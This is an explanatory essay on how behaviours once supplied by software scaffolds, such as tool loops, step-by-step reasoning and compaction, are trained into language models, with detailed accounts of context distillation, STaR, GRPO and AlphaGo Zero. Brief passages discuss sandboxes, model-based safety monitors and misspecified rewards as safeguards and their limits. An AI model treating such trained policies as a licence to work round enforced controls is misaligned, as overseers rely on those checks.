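# How Functions of AI Scaffolds Are Absorbed into Trained Models, and What This Means for Claims About Model Limits

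## Scaffolds, bare models and what it means to absorb a function

A large language model is a program that continues text. By itself it cannot open a file, look something up or remember an earlier conversation. Most current uses, such as answering questions with sources or repairing software, rely on a layer of ordinary software around the model. This layer writes the model's prompts, calls it repeatedly, gives it tools, keeps its notes and checks its output. Engineers call it a scaffold or, increasingly, a harness. A bare model is one called with a plain request and no scaffold.

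The border between the two layers moves when developers train a model to do by itself what a scaffold did for an earlier model. This training is called absorption, and it has happened several times. Step-by-step reasoning is the best-known case. In 2022 users had to ask for it in the prompt, but by late 2024 OpenAI had released o1, which did it unprompted.

People who doubt that current AI can become dangerous often point to something models cannot do. Many such failures are specific to one model in one set-up at one date. If later training can supply what was missing, the failure is weak evidence about the next model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) similarly warns engineers that assumptions about what a model can't do "grow stale".

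### From a forward pass to a loop

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles them. Software turns the prompt into a list of integers, each standing for an entry in the model's vocabulary, then samples new tokens from the model and turns them back into text. To produce each token, the model runs the input through all its layers once, which is called a forward pass. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and starts the next pass on the longer text.

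A model can do a lot of computation in one pass. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes when the prompt is 36+59. One pathway produced a rough answer, near 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and the two combined to give 95. They traced a simplified stand-in for the model, so this is a well-supported hypothesis about the mechanism more than a full account. But the number of layers does not grow with the difficulty of the question, so each pass has a fixed depth of computation. A model gets more depth by writing, because every token it produces becomes input to later passes.

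The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that one call to a model can hold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens. By default, the model retains nothing from the window after the call ends. With a stateless programming interface (API) such as Anthropic's, the scaffold must resend the earlier conversation, past actions and tool descriptions at every turn.

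That resending is what makes the basic loop possible. In Bolin's account it goes like this:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool, for example a shell command to print the contents of a README file.
3. If it is a tool request, the scaffold runs the command and appends the output to the prompt.
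4. The scaffold calls the model again with the longer prompt, and repeats until a final message comes back.

A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The model only writes these calls as text in an agreed format. The software around it runs them, as Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains to students.

There is less agreement on how much of the surrounding software counts as scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) defines a scaffold narrowly, as software that keeps the model fixed, calls it repeatedly, maintains state and chooses later queries based on earlier answers. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts all code, configuration and execution logic other than the model. This wide definition includes even a fixed prompt template, and it is more useful for following absorption because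 step-by-step reasoning began as just a way of wording prompts. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) also uses a wide definition and collects evidence of how much the scaffold matters. For example, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one.

### One sum, three set-ups

In a made-up task, someone wants the total of 400 invoices listed in a file, one per row, each with an amount and a column for notes.

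With a plain call to a 2022-style model, the user has to paste the rows into the prompt because the model cannot read the disk. The model starts its answer immediately, so it has to produce the leading digits of the total in the next few forward passes, taking all 400 numbers into account. A mechanism like the one for 36+59 is unlikely to work for that many numbers. The model will probably give a total that is plausible in size but wrong.

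Now a programmer puts the same model inside a hand-written loop. The script reads the first five lines of the file, pastes them into a prompt and requests Python code that adds up the amount column. It then runs the returned code on the whole file. If the code crashes, the script sends the error message to the model and tries again, up to three times. Finally, it pastes the printed total into a new prompt and requests a sentence for the user. The arithmetic is now exact, because Python does it. But the programmer decided nearly everything in advance, including that code was the right approach, that five lines were enough to see the format, and that the script should retry only after a crash. If row 212 is a refund that a clerk marked in the notes column instead of with a minus sign, nothing crashes and the loop reports a wrong total.

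The third set-up uses a model trained in this kind of work, and its scaffold contains almost no plan. The scaffold offers one tool, for running commands, and repeats Bolin's cycle until the model replies without requesting a tool. The model might print a few rows, write the sum, search the notes column, find the refund, correct the script, run it again and stop. The scaffold does not prescribe that order. A model can learn such behaviour through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. When OpenAI (2025) announced its o3 and o4-mini models, it said it had used this method to teach them when to use tools as well as how.

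### Decision policy, external resource, enforced guarantee

The third model has clearly absorbed part of the programmer's loop, but Python is still a separate program and the file is still on a disk. Each function of a scaffold has up to three parts, and training affects them differently. The decision policy determines what to do next, the external resource supplies something the model lacks, and the enforced guarantee holds whatever the model does.

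| Function in the invoice task | Decision policy | External resource | Enforced guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | Which file to open, and how many rows to look at | The disk | A sandbox that blocks every other folder |
| Adding up | When to write code, and what code | The Python interpreter | A time limit that kills a runaway script |
| Checking | Whether the total looks wrong, and what to try then | A control total from the accounts | A rule that rejects any answer that differs from it |
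| Stopping | When the answer is good enough | None | A cap on the number of calls |

The decision policies moved from the hand-written loop into the trained model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets. The entries in the other two columns did not move. This is the usual pattern, and most statements that a model has absorbed a function are true only of the policy.

Anthropic's advice to engineers includes an example similar to the invoices. Builders of scaffolds often assume that every tool result should go back through the model's context window, so a question about one column of a large table uses tokens for the whole table. A builder could hard-code a filter, but Anthropic recommends giving the model a tool for running code so that it can do its own filtering. Anthropic describes this as moving the orchestration decision from the harness to the model. On BrowseComp, a test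 of finding hard-to-find facts on the web, letting Claude Opus 4.6 filter its own tool outputs raised accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%. The weights were the same in both cases, so the gain came from letting the model make a decision it could already make better than the scaffold, and not from absorption.

External resources vary more in whether training can absorb them. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without a calculator, so training can make a resource unnecessary for small cases. But training cannot give a model information that did not exist when the developer fixed the weights, such as this morning's invoices.

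Training changes how likely a model is to do something, but a guarantee is supposed to hold even in the unlikely case. Gertler and colleagues make the same distinction for written instructions, writing that guidance in the context window is "not an enforced permission rule" and that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. In Codex, the prompt specifies which folders the model may write to and when to ask the user for permission, while a sandbox separately restricts what the shell tool can do. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only that tool, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, an engineer's commentary, McAteer (2026) goes further and argues that permissions no longer exist once a model has absorbed them.

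The three parts sometimes overlap. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, has a mode in which a second copy of Claude reads each command and judges whether it is safe to run. This check takes the place of a guarantee, but it is itself a policy and can make mistakes. Anthropic advises using the mode only for tasks where the user trusts the general direction of the work.

### A plain call in 2022 and in 2026

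What a model returns in response to a plain request has changed over time, so the "bare model" is not a fixed baseline for measuring what scaffolds add. When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, it had no tools, no search and no reasoning, according to McAteer's summary. The first token it generated after a request was already part of the answer.

The strongest OpenAI models no longer offer that kind of call. According to OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models, they produce hidden reasoning tokens before the visible answer, from a few hundred to tens of thousands depending on the problem. Developers can set the reasoning effort, and several models default to "medium". GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set it to "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists some cheaper models that still accept that setting, including GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. Even with reasoning set to "none", these models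 differ from a 2022 model because their weights have been through years of further training.

Other features, such as tools and compaction, work only if the developer turns them on in the request. With compaction, OpenAI's server replaces older material with a condensed version once a conversation passes a set number of tokens. So two people who both report a score for "the bare model" in 2026 may have measured quite different systems, and the score means little without the date, the effort setting and the list of options.

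Some of what a plain call now includes is in the weights and some is scaffold that the provider runs on its own servers, but the two look alike to the customer. Compaction shows how a function can move to the provider's servers without any training. In an early version of Codex, by Bolin's account, the user typed a command, the scaffold sent the conversation to the model with instructions to summarise it, and the summary became the new starting point. OpenAI later built a dedicated endpoint on its servers for this, and Codex began calling it automatically. Absorption came separately, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a model "natively trained" (McAteer quotes the announcement) to work across several context windows through compaction. The token threshold that triggers compaction is still ordinary code.

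For some products, an outsider cannot tell which of the two has happened. OpenAI's "pro" mode does more model work for a single request and bills for the total. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro* page mentions support for "multi-turn model interactions before responding", which suggests a loop on the server, but OpenAI does not describe how the mode works.

Behavior trained into a model's weights is copied with them, including when someone downloads an open model, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a server-side loop without releasing a new model. *Harness-Zero* (2026) starts from the observation that improving a scaffold leaves the model unchanged, so the gains stay tied to that scaffold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "harness distillation" for deliberately training those gains into the weights so that engineers can remove the scaffold. Only gains trained into the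 weights count as absorbed. Gertler and colleagues concede that the boundary between model and harness is not always sharp, because developers now do much of their later training with the model inside a particular scaffold.

### The path from outside scaffold to model

The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of puzzle benchmarks meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the latest benchmark, it expects the best and most general ideas to reach models in three stages. First, independent researchers build a scaffold around someone else's model. Then the model's developer builds its own version in-house. Finally, the developer releases a model with the behaviour built in.

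The paper's example is chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. According to the paper, it began as an outside scaffold that DeepMind wrapped around OpenAI's GPT-3, though the 2022 research came from Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind the following year. OpenAI then developed the idea internally under the names Q* and Strawberry and released it as o1.

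One example and a forecast are not much evidence for a general law, and the Foundation has an interest in the claim because it helps justify keeping scaffolded entries off the official leaderboard. The paper also doesn't clearly distinguish provider-run software from trained weights. It describes ideas as ending up "behind the model API layer", which would be true of either. The Foundation has the same difficulty in its own testing, where it gives models no tools but acknowledges that they could be using their own behind an interface it calls "a blackbox".

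The forecast depends heavily on the condition that an idea be general. The Foundation had researchers build scaffolds around three of its public puzzle environments, then tried the scaffolds on the rest. One scaffold took Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to nearly full marks on a variant of one environment but left it at zero on another. A scaffold like that consists largely of its builders' knowledge of particular puzzles. The instruction "Write out your reasoning before you answer" helps with algebra, law and debugging, so a developer has a much better reason to train it into a model.

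## Training methods that move a scaffold's behaviour into the weights

Developers have four main ways to train a model to reason step by step without being told to. The least demanding method needs only a prompt that asks for this reasoning. The other three need, respectively, questions with known answers, tasks that software can score, and temporary guidance that the developer removes before release. One training run can combine several methods.

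### Copying the effect of a prompt

Context distillation trains a model to respond without a particular prompt as it would with that prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) introduced the method to replace a 4,600-word prompt made up of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt improved the models' behaviour, but it filled part of the context window and added computing time to every call.

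Training a model on the text of a prompt does not have the same effect as putting the prompt in its context. Askell and colleagues tried a toy version with the numbers 1 to 63. With this list in its context, a model gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model trained on the list learns only to expect similar lists, so it does not open with 64 and has to see the start of a sequence before it continues the count.

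Context distillation copies the model's reaction to the prompt instead. Training minimises this loss:

$$L = D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(y \mid c, x)\;\|\;p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here c is the prompt, x is the rest of the input and y is the next token. The old model sees the prompt and keeps its original weights, while the new model is trained without the prompt. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old model's. It is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the old probability times the logarithm of the ratio of old to new. The sum is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

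Suppose the instruction "Write out your reasoning before you answer" raises the probability that a response opens with "First" from 5% to 70%. If we count all other tokens as one group, the loss starts at 0.7 ln(0.7/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.95), or about 1.5. Training raises the new model's probability from 5% towards 70%, and the loss falls towards zero.

Askell and colleagues put the prompt in front of many text samples, half of them ordinary web and book text and half Stack Exchange questions. They ran their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, on these samples and stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely tokens at every position. Then they trained models of all sizes to match those probabilities without the prompt. Nobody had to write or grade an answer. When contractors later compared the distilled 52-billion-parameter model with the prompted one, they preferred the distilled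 model 46% of the time, so it did slightly worse. Shortening the prompt to a single conversation had about the same effect (47%).

The student can at best equal the original model with its prompt, and its answers may become less varied, as *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out while proposing a rival method. A prompt also cannot supply an external resource. Askell and colleagues worried that a prompted model might imply that it can book a flight. Distilling that prompt would train the implication into the weights without giving the model access to a booking system.

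### Training on the attempts that worked

Context distillation copies the prompted model's mistakes along with its successes. A developer with an answer key can keep only the successes. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, did this for step-by-step reasoning with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters:

1. Put about ten worked examples in front of each question, so that the model writes out its reasoning before its answer.
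2. Discard every attempt that ends in a wrong answer.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the attempts that remain.
4. Repeat from step 1 with the fine-tuned model until accuracy levels off.

The idea comes from expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017. In that method, a fast "apprentice" learns to imitate a slower "expert", and the improved apprentice then becomes the basis of the next expert. STaR uses a fixed answer key in place of the expert.

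On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 72.5% after STaR. That nearly equalled the score of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. But most of the rise had little to do with reasoning, since GPT-J reached 60.0% when Zelikman and colleagues trained it to give only the answer. The 72.5% result also came from training with the worked examples still in the inputs, and leaving them out gave 69.9%. The learned reasoning therefore added about 10 to 12 points. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, STaR raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for training on answers alone.

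A model trained this way learns nothing from questions it never gets right. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by showing the model the correct answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that leads to it, and deleting the hint from the training example. With these hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round, but accuracy on GSM8K barely changed. The starting model also has to succeed more often than chance, and GPT-2 was too weak for the method to work even in arithmetic. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), this kind of training often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

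### Reinforcement learning inside the loop

STaR's filter is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Zelikman and colleagues derive this from the expected number of correct answers, J, which both methods try to raise. The gradient of J, meaning the direction in which to change the weights, is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

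For question x, the model writes reasoning r̂ and answer ŷ. The indicator in front is 1 if ŷ equals the correct answer y and 0 otherwise. A wrong attempt therefore contributes zero, just as if the filter had removed it.

Fuller versions sample several attempts at each task and learn from the failures too, by making them less likely. They also work on long loops with tools. In the invoice task, a developer would give the model its command tool, let it work until it stops, and compare its total with the correct one. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model reached its answer. The model finds the refund more often when it searches the notes column, so training makes that search more likely without anyone writing a rule about notes. This kind of training produced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

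A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times. An attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight attempts succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The success gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, and training shifts the model towards what it did in the successful attempt. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

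This makes hard tasks very inefficient to train on. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, give the probability that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures, when each attempt succeeds with probability p:

$$u(p) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

In a group of eight attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is about 15% at a success rate of 2%, and about 94% at 30%. *PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains on 16 tasks per step with eight attempts at each, so the model would learn from only two or three of the 16 tasks at a 2% success rate, compared with 15 at 30%. The chance drops again when tasks become too easy, falling to 34% at a success rate of 95%, because most groups then contain only successes.

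Even when a group has mixed results, each attempt gets a single reward for all its steps, so an attempt with nine good steps and one fatal mistake counts against all ten.

### Guidance that the developer later removes

If a hint in the prompt lifts a model's success rate from 2% to 30%, about six times as many groups give a learning signal. Several teams built training methods on this effect in 2026. They use "scaffold" as education researchers do, to mean temporary help that a teacher withdraws as the learner improves. Here the help is text in the prompt, such as a strategy, a hint or part of a solution. Tools and environments stay in place during testing, so these experiments examine how models absorb decision policies, not external resources.

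The model may learn to follow the hint but still fail without it. SkillRL, an earlier method, trains a model with a growing library of written skills and keeps the library in the prompt after training. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of removing the library on ALFWorld, a text game in which the model does household tasks such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. In *SkillScaffold*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop, to make the same comparison for Evolving-RL, which trains a model on skills drawn from its own experience.

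| Training method | Benchmark and model size | Success with guidance | Success without guidance | GRPO with no guidance at any stage | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.9% | Shi and colleagues |
| SkillRL | ALFWorld, 7 billion | 91.4% | 84.8% | 71.7% | Shi and colleagues |
| PATS | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 79.1% | 80.7% | 67.9% | Shi and colleagues |
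| PATS | ALFWorld, 7 billion | 90.0% | 89.3% | 71.7% | Shi and colleagues |
| Evolving-RL | WebShop, 8 billion | 41.8% | 27.7% | 36.5% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Evolving-RL | ALFWorld, 8 billion | 74.8% | 77.0% | 85.6% | Zhong and colleagues |

Models often, but not always, come to depend on the guidance. This dependence can make a model perform worse than if it had never had help, as happened with SkillRL on the smaller model.

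PATS avoids this by changing the guidance as the model improves. The guidance starts empty. After each training step, a separate model reads summaries of recent successes and failures and edits the guidance for each type of task. It adds advice while the success rate is below 30%, revises it between 30% and 85%, and above 85% deletes what has become redundant. The resulting models do about equally well with and without the guidance. Part of their lead over plain GRPO comes from a round of supervised training that the GRPO models did not get. With that round but no guidance, the smaller model scored 73.6%, so the guidance accounts for about 7 points of its 13-point lead.

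Shi and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment to test whether the content of the guidance was moving into the weights, using a fixed set of ten rules and no new hints. They collected 24 successful transcripts that the original model had produced with the rules in its prompt, then measured the probability that the model in training assigned to these transcripts with and without the rules. The gap between the two shrank by 38.3% in 50 training steps, so the rules in the prompt were adding less than before. When playing without the rules, this model succeeded 23.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a model trained without them. Putting the rules back in the prompt raised the first model's success rate to 34.4%, so much of their effect still depended on having them there.

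This is weak evidence for absorption in general. The difference between 23.0% and 17.7% is within the variation between training runs, and there were only 16 test tasks. The 24 transcripts came from two game files, 16 of them from a single task. Shi and colleagues limit the finding to that narrow set of tasks.

SkillScaffold uses one model both to attempt tasks and to write skills. For each task, the model makes four attempts without help, then writes candidate skills based on how they went. The software scores each skill by whether adding it to the prompt makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. If the best skill has a positive score, the model makes four more attempts with it. Otherwise it makes those four without help too, so at least half of all practice is unguided.

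To test for absorption, Zhong and colleagues picked out training tasks on which skills had helped at an early stage, and tried them again later with no skills in the prompt. Success had risen on all four benchmarks:

- 19.7 points on WebShop (95% interval 0.0 to 39.5)
- 29.6 points on ALFWorld (20.4 to 38.9)
- 65.0 points on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments (56.0 to 73.5)
- 16.6 points on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service (10.7 to 22.5)

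The interval excludes zero on every benchmark except WebShop. But the model had kept training in the meantime, which would probably have improved its results even without skills, and the comparison has no control group that practised without them. A better estimate of the skills' effect comes from a run in which the model learned to write skills but never received them during its attempts. That run scored 90.3% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on WebShop, against 94.8% and 45.1% for the full method, which suggests that practising with skills added about four points.

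In AutoScaffold, a much stronger model, GPT-5.5, writes guidance for the student. Every ten training steps, it reviews the student's record and writes a strategy for each type of task where it finds a need. In one ALFWorld run, the student often put down only one object when the task called for two, so GPT-5.5 added advice on finding the second. The system tests each new strategy on tasks reserved for testing before using it. At most half of the groups in each task type get a strategy, so the student also practises without one.

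When tested without guidance, the 1.5-billion-parameter student succeeded on 93.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 86.7% for a model trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning but no guidance. On questions that require a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter student gained 4.0 points, reaching 46.1%. Gains in mathematics were smaller, at 1.4 and 2.0 points in two set-ups. Most of the baseline scores come from earlier publications. The students also learned partly from GPT-5.5, so some of the gains reflect a stronger model's knowledge.

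In Zhang and colleagues' variations on the method, unguided success fell to 86.0% when every group received a strategy, slightly below the result of training with no help. It fell to 79.8% without the trial on separate tasks, and to 78.6% with a fixed library of skills written for another project. Guidance can thus be worse than none when every group receives it or when it doesn't fit the student's current mistakes.

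### Search as a teacher in AlphaGo Zero

Training a network on the output of its own scaffold is older than today's language models. DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses the network to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations per move during training. The search calculates its own move probabilities from how often it explored each move, and these are usually much better than the network's. Training moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and its estimate towards the actual winner. The improved network then guides the next round of search.

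For the moves, the loss is −π·log p, where π is the search's probabilities and p is the network's. This differs from the KL divergence between them only by a term that the network's weights do not affect, so the operation is the same as in context distillation, with a search in place of the prompt. Askell and colleagues distilled a fixed prompt once, whereas AlphaGo Zero repeats the operation, and each round of training makes the search stronger and so provides a better target.

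After 40 days of training, Silver and colleagues measured the program's strength with and without the search. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network alone, playing its most probable move, had 3,055. A 200-point gap means the stronger side wins 75% of the time, so at a gap of 2,130 the network would lose practically every game. Still, the network had absorbed a great deal, since its rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the search program that beat the European champion in 2015.

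So a network can learn a lot from a scaffold and still be far weaker without it. The search remained useful partly because every improvement to the network also improved the search. The comparison with language models is imperfect, because AlphaGo Zero's network had to choose its move in a single pass, while a language model can write out a search over thousands of tokens. How well this works depends on the search method. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* describes models of different sizes trained on records of searches that solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. With a search method called A*, the accuracy gap between model and scaffold shrank from 0.65 to 0.13 as the models grew, but none of them closed it. With another method, VGB, the largest models were more accurate than the scaffold.

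### Why a checkable reward makes a function easier to absorb

Filtering attempts and reinforcement learning both require telling good attempts from bad ones on a large scale, and any mistakes in that judgment become part of the training. In Go, a program can use the rules to score every finished game exactly with almost no computation, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from 29 million games without a human judge.

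Suppose a model reasons soundly on 10% of questions and guesses on the rest. If each question has five options, a fifth of the guesses will be right, which is 18% of all attempts. The filter keeps 28% of the attempts, and nearly two-thirds of those contain bad reasoning. If the answer is instead a number that a guess would hit once in a thousand times, less than 1% of the kept attempts contain bad reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues ran into this problem when they made the model's sampling more random to get more correct answers. More of the correct answers then came with faulty reasoning, and the trained models got worse.

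A check can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. If the reward in the invoice task only requires the script to run without an error, the model will learn to write scripts that don't crash, but they may still miss the refund in row 212. If the reward also requires the total to match a control total from the accounts, the model is rewarded for finding the refund.

This favours scaffold functions that usually lead to a result software can test, such as deciding when to run code, search for a fact or retry after an error. It is much harder to test whether a summary kept the details that will matter later, or whether a question to the user was worth the interruption. People or another model can grade such work, but this is slower or less reliable than checking against an answer key. Context distillation needs no grades, but it only makes the model as good as it already was with the prompt.

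## How step-by-step reasoning went from a prompt to a trained habit

The first language models to reason in written steps learned to do so in training, several years before anyone got the same effect from a prompt. Ling and colleagues trained a model on worked solutions to algebra problems in 2017, and Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on solutions to grade-school math problems in 2021. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) recounts that, around the same time, Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mainly to work out what a program would do.

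Training on worked solutions required people to write thousands of them. Prompting replaced it because it took less work. Training then returned in a form that didn't need people to write the reasoning, so the history is less direct than the ARC Prize Foundation's path from outside scaffold to model.

### Eight worked examples in a prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved the worked solutions into the prompt. At the time, people usually prompted a model with a few questions and their answers, followed by a new question. Wei and colleagues added a few sentences of reasoning before each answer. They wrote eight examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of maths problems. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the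 prompt contained ordinary examples. With the worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

The accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K. The previous record was 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for these problems and paired with a second model to check its answers.

To find out why this worked, Wei and colleagues tested three other prompts. Having the model write only an equation before its answer barely helped on GSM8K, where most of the difficulty is turning the question into an equation. They also had it write a row of dots as long as the equation, to test whether extra tokens help simply by giving the model more forward passes. The dots made almost no difference, and reasoning written after the answer didn't help much either. So the gain depended on what the model wrote and on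 writing it before the answer.

The method needed a model of roughly 100 billion parameters. Most models under 10 billion did worse with it, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. It also did little for problems that take only one step.

Wording mattered too, at least outside arithmetic. On a task that asked whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it, one researcher's examples gave 99.6% accuracy and another's gave 71.4%, compared with 50% for ordinary prompting. Two researchers couldn't write examples that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote examples that led it to do the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, they could easily have concluded that the model couldn't reverse a list.

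### A sentence and a vote

A few months later, Kojima and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the effect without examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. Then they called the model again with that reasoning in the prompt and a phrase asking for the final number. The fixed phrases and two calls were still a scaffold, though a very small one. With a version of GPT-3, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that this method made chain-of-thought prompting easy to use.

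In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a loop that sampled many chains of thought for the same question, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. This works when incorrect chains reach many different answers while correct ones agree. Sampling forty chains per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K by about 18 points, to 74.4%.

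By early 2023, the instruction to think step by step had already become less useful. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When Do You Need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, found that ChatGPT wrote out its steps on arithmetic problems unasked. Adding the instruction no longer helped on those problems, although it still helped on some other kinds of reasoning. They suspected that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on such problems with the instruction included, so the model now behaved as if it were always there. If they were right, ChatGPT had been trained to write out its steps well before anyone spoke of reasoning models.

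### Rewarding the answer and leaving the steps to the model

A model trained to imitate short, tidy solutions sees few examples of someone getting stuck and starting again. Reinforcement learning on final answers changed that. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the company's turning point to mid-2023. That was when a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced Pachocki that OpenAI could scale up training in which models "form their own chains of thought".

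OpenAI released o1-preview, its first product trained to reason step by step, in September 2024. In its announcement, the company said o1 had learned to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when the current one wasn't working. On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for strong secondary-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

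OpenAI published little about the method and hid o1's chains of thought from users. According to Pachocki, the company hid them mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it, and secondarily to prevent others from distilling the model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025, together with its model R1. The most informative part is an experiment called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been through pretraining but no later training as an assistant, and applied reinforcement learning directly, without any worked solutions:

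1. The prompt described an assistant that first thinks and then answers, and told the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate markers. It gave no advice on how to reason.
2. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem.
3. Software scored every attempt. For maths it compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming it ran the code against tests. It added a second reward, with the same weight, for using the markers correctly.
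4. The GRPO algorithm updated the model's weights from these scores.

The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, yet the model's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 21. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it often stopped partway through a solution, reconsidered and began again. The loop from 2022, here a majority vote over 64 attempts, still raised the final score from 71.0% to 86.7%.

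R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To train R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought, then alternated reinforcement learning with more supervised training. R1 reached 79.8%. DeepSeek also used R1's output to train smaller models. Copying the habit from a model that already has it is evidently much easier than developing it again, since a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6%, compared with 47.0% for one trained directly with reinforcement learning.

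Reasoning models still write out the steps, and on hard problems they need the extra sequential computation that writing provides. Training moved into the weights the policy for deciding whether a problem calls for reasoning, how long to continue and when to abandon an approach. Earlier, STaR had mostly strengthened the steps themselves by training on short chains of reasoning selected by their answers.

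The models still relied partly on outside prompting to reason step by step. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a prompt that instructed it to reason. It also advised people running R1 to have their software insert the marker that opens the reasoning block, because R1 sometimes skipped its reasoning without it.

The length of a model's reasoning still depends heavily on settings. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) compared two modes of Google's Gemini 3 on the same grid puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while the more expensive Deep Think used 138,000. The report found that higher modes tend to write more even when a task doesn't need it, so these models are still far from precise about when to stop. It also quotes reasoning in which Claude Opus 4.5, without being prompted, flags that its solution might break one of a puzzle's constraints and goes back to look for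 another arrangement.

### The old prompts on the new models

If a model has already been trained to do what a prompt asks, adding the prompt should make little difference. Meincke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They asked several models 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times each, sometimes telling them to think step by step and sometimes to answer directly. Among models without reasoning training, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most from the step-by-step instruction, about 13%. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about 3% worse. The reasoning models also took 20% to 80% longer to answer when told to think step by step.

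The comparison with direct answers probably overstates the prompt's benefit. Many of the ordinary models wrote out steps by default, so the prompt helped them less when the alternative was no instruction. By 2025, the 2022 prompt was nearly redundant for them too.

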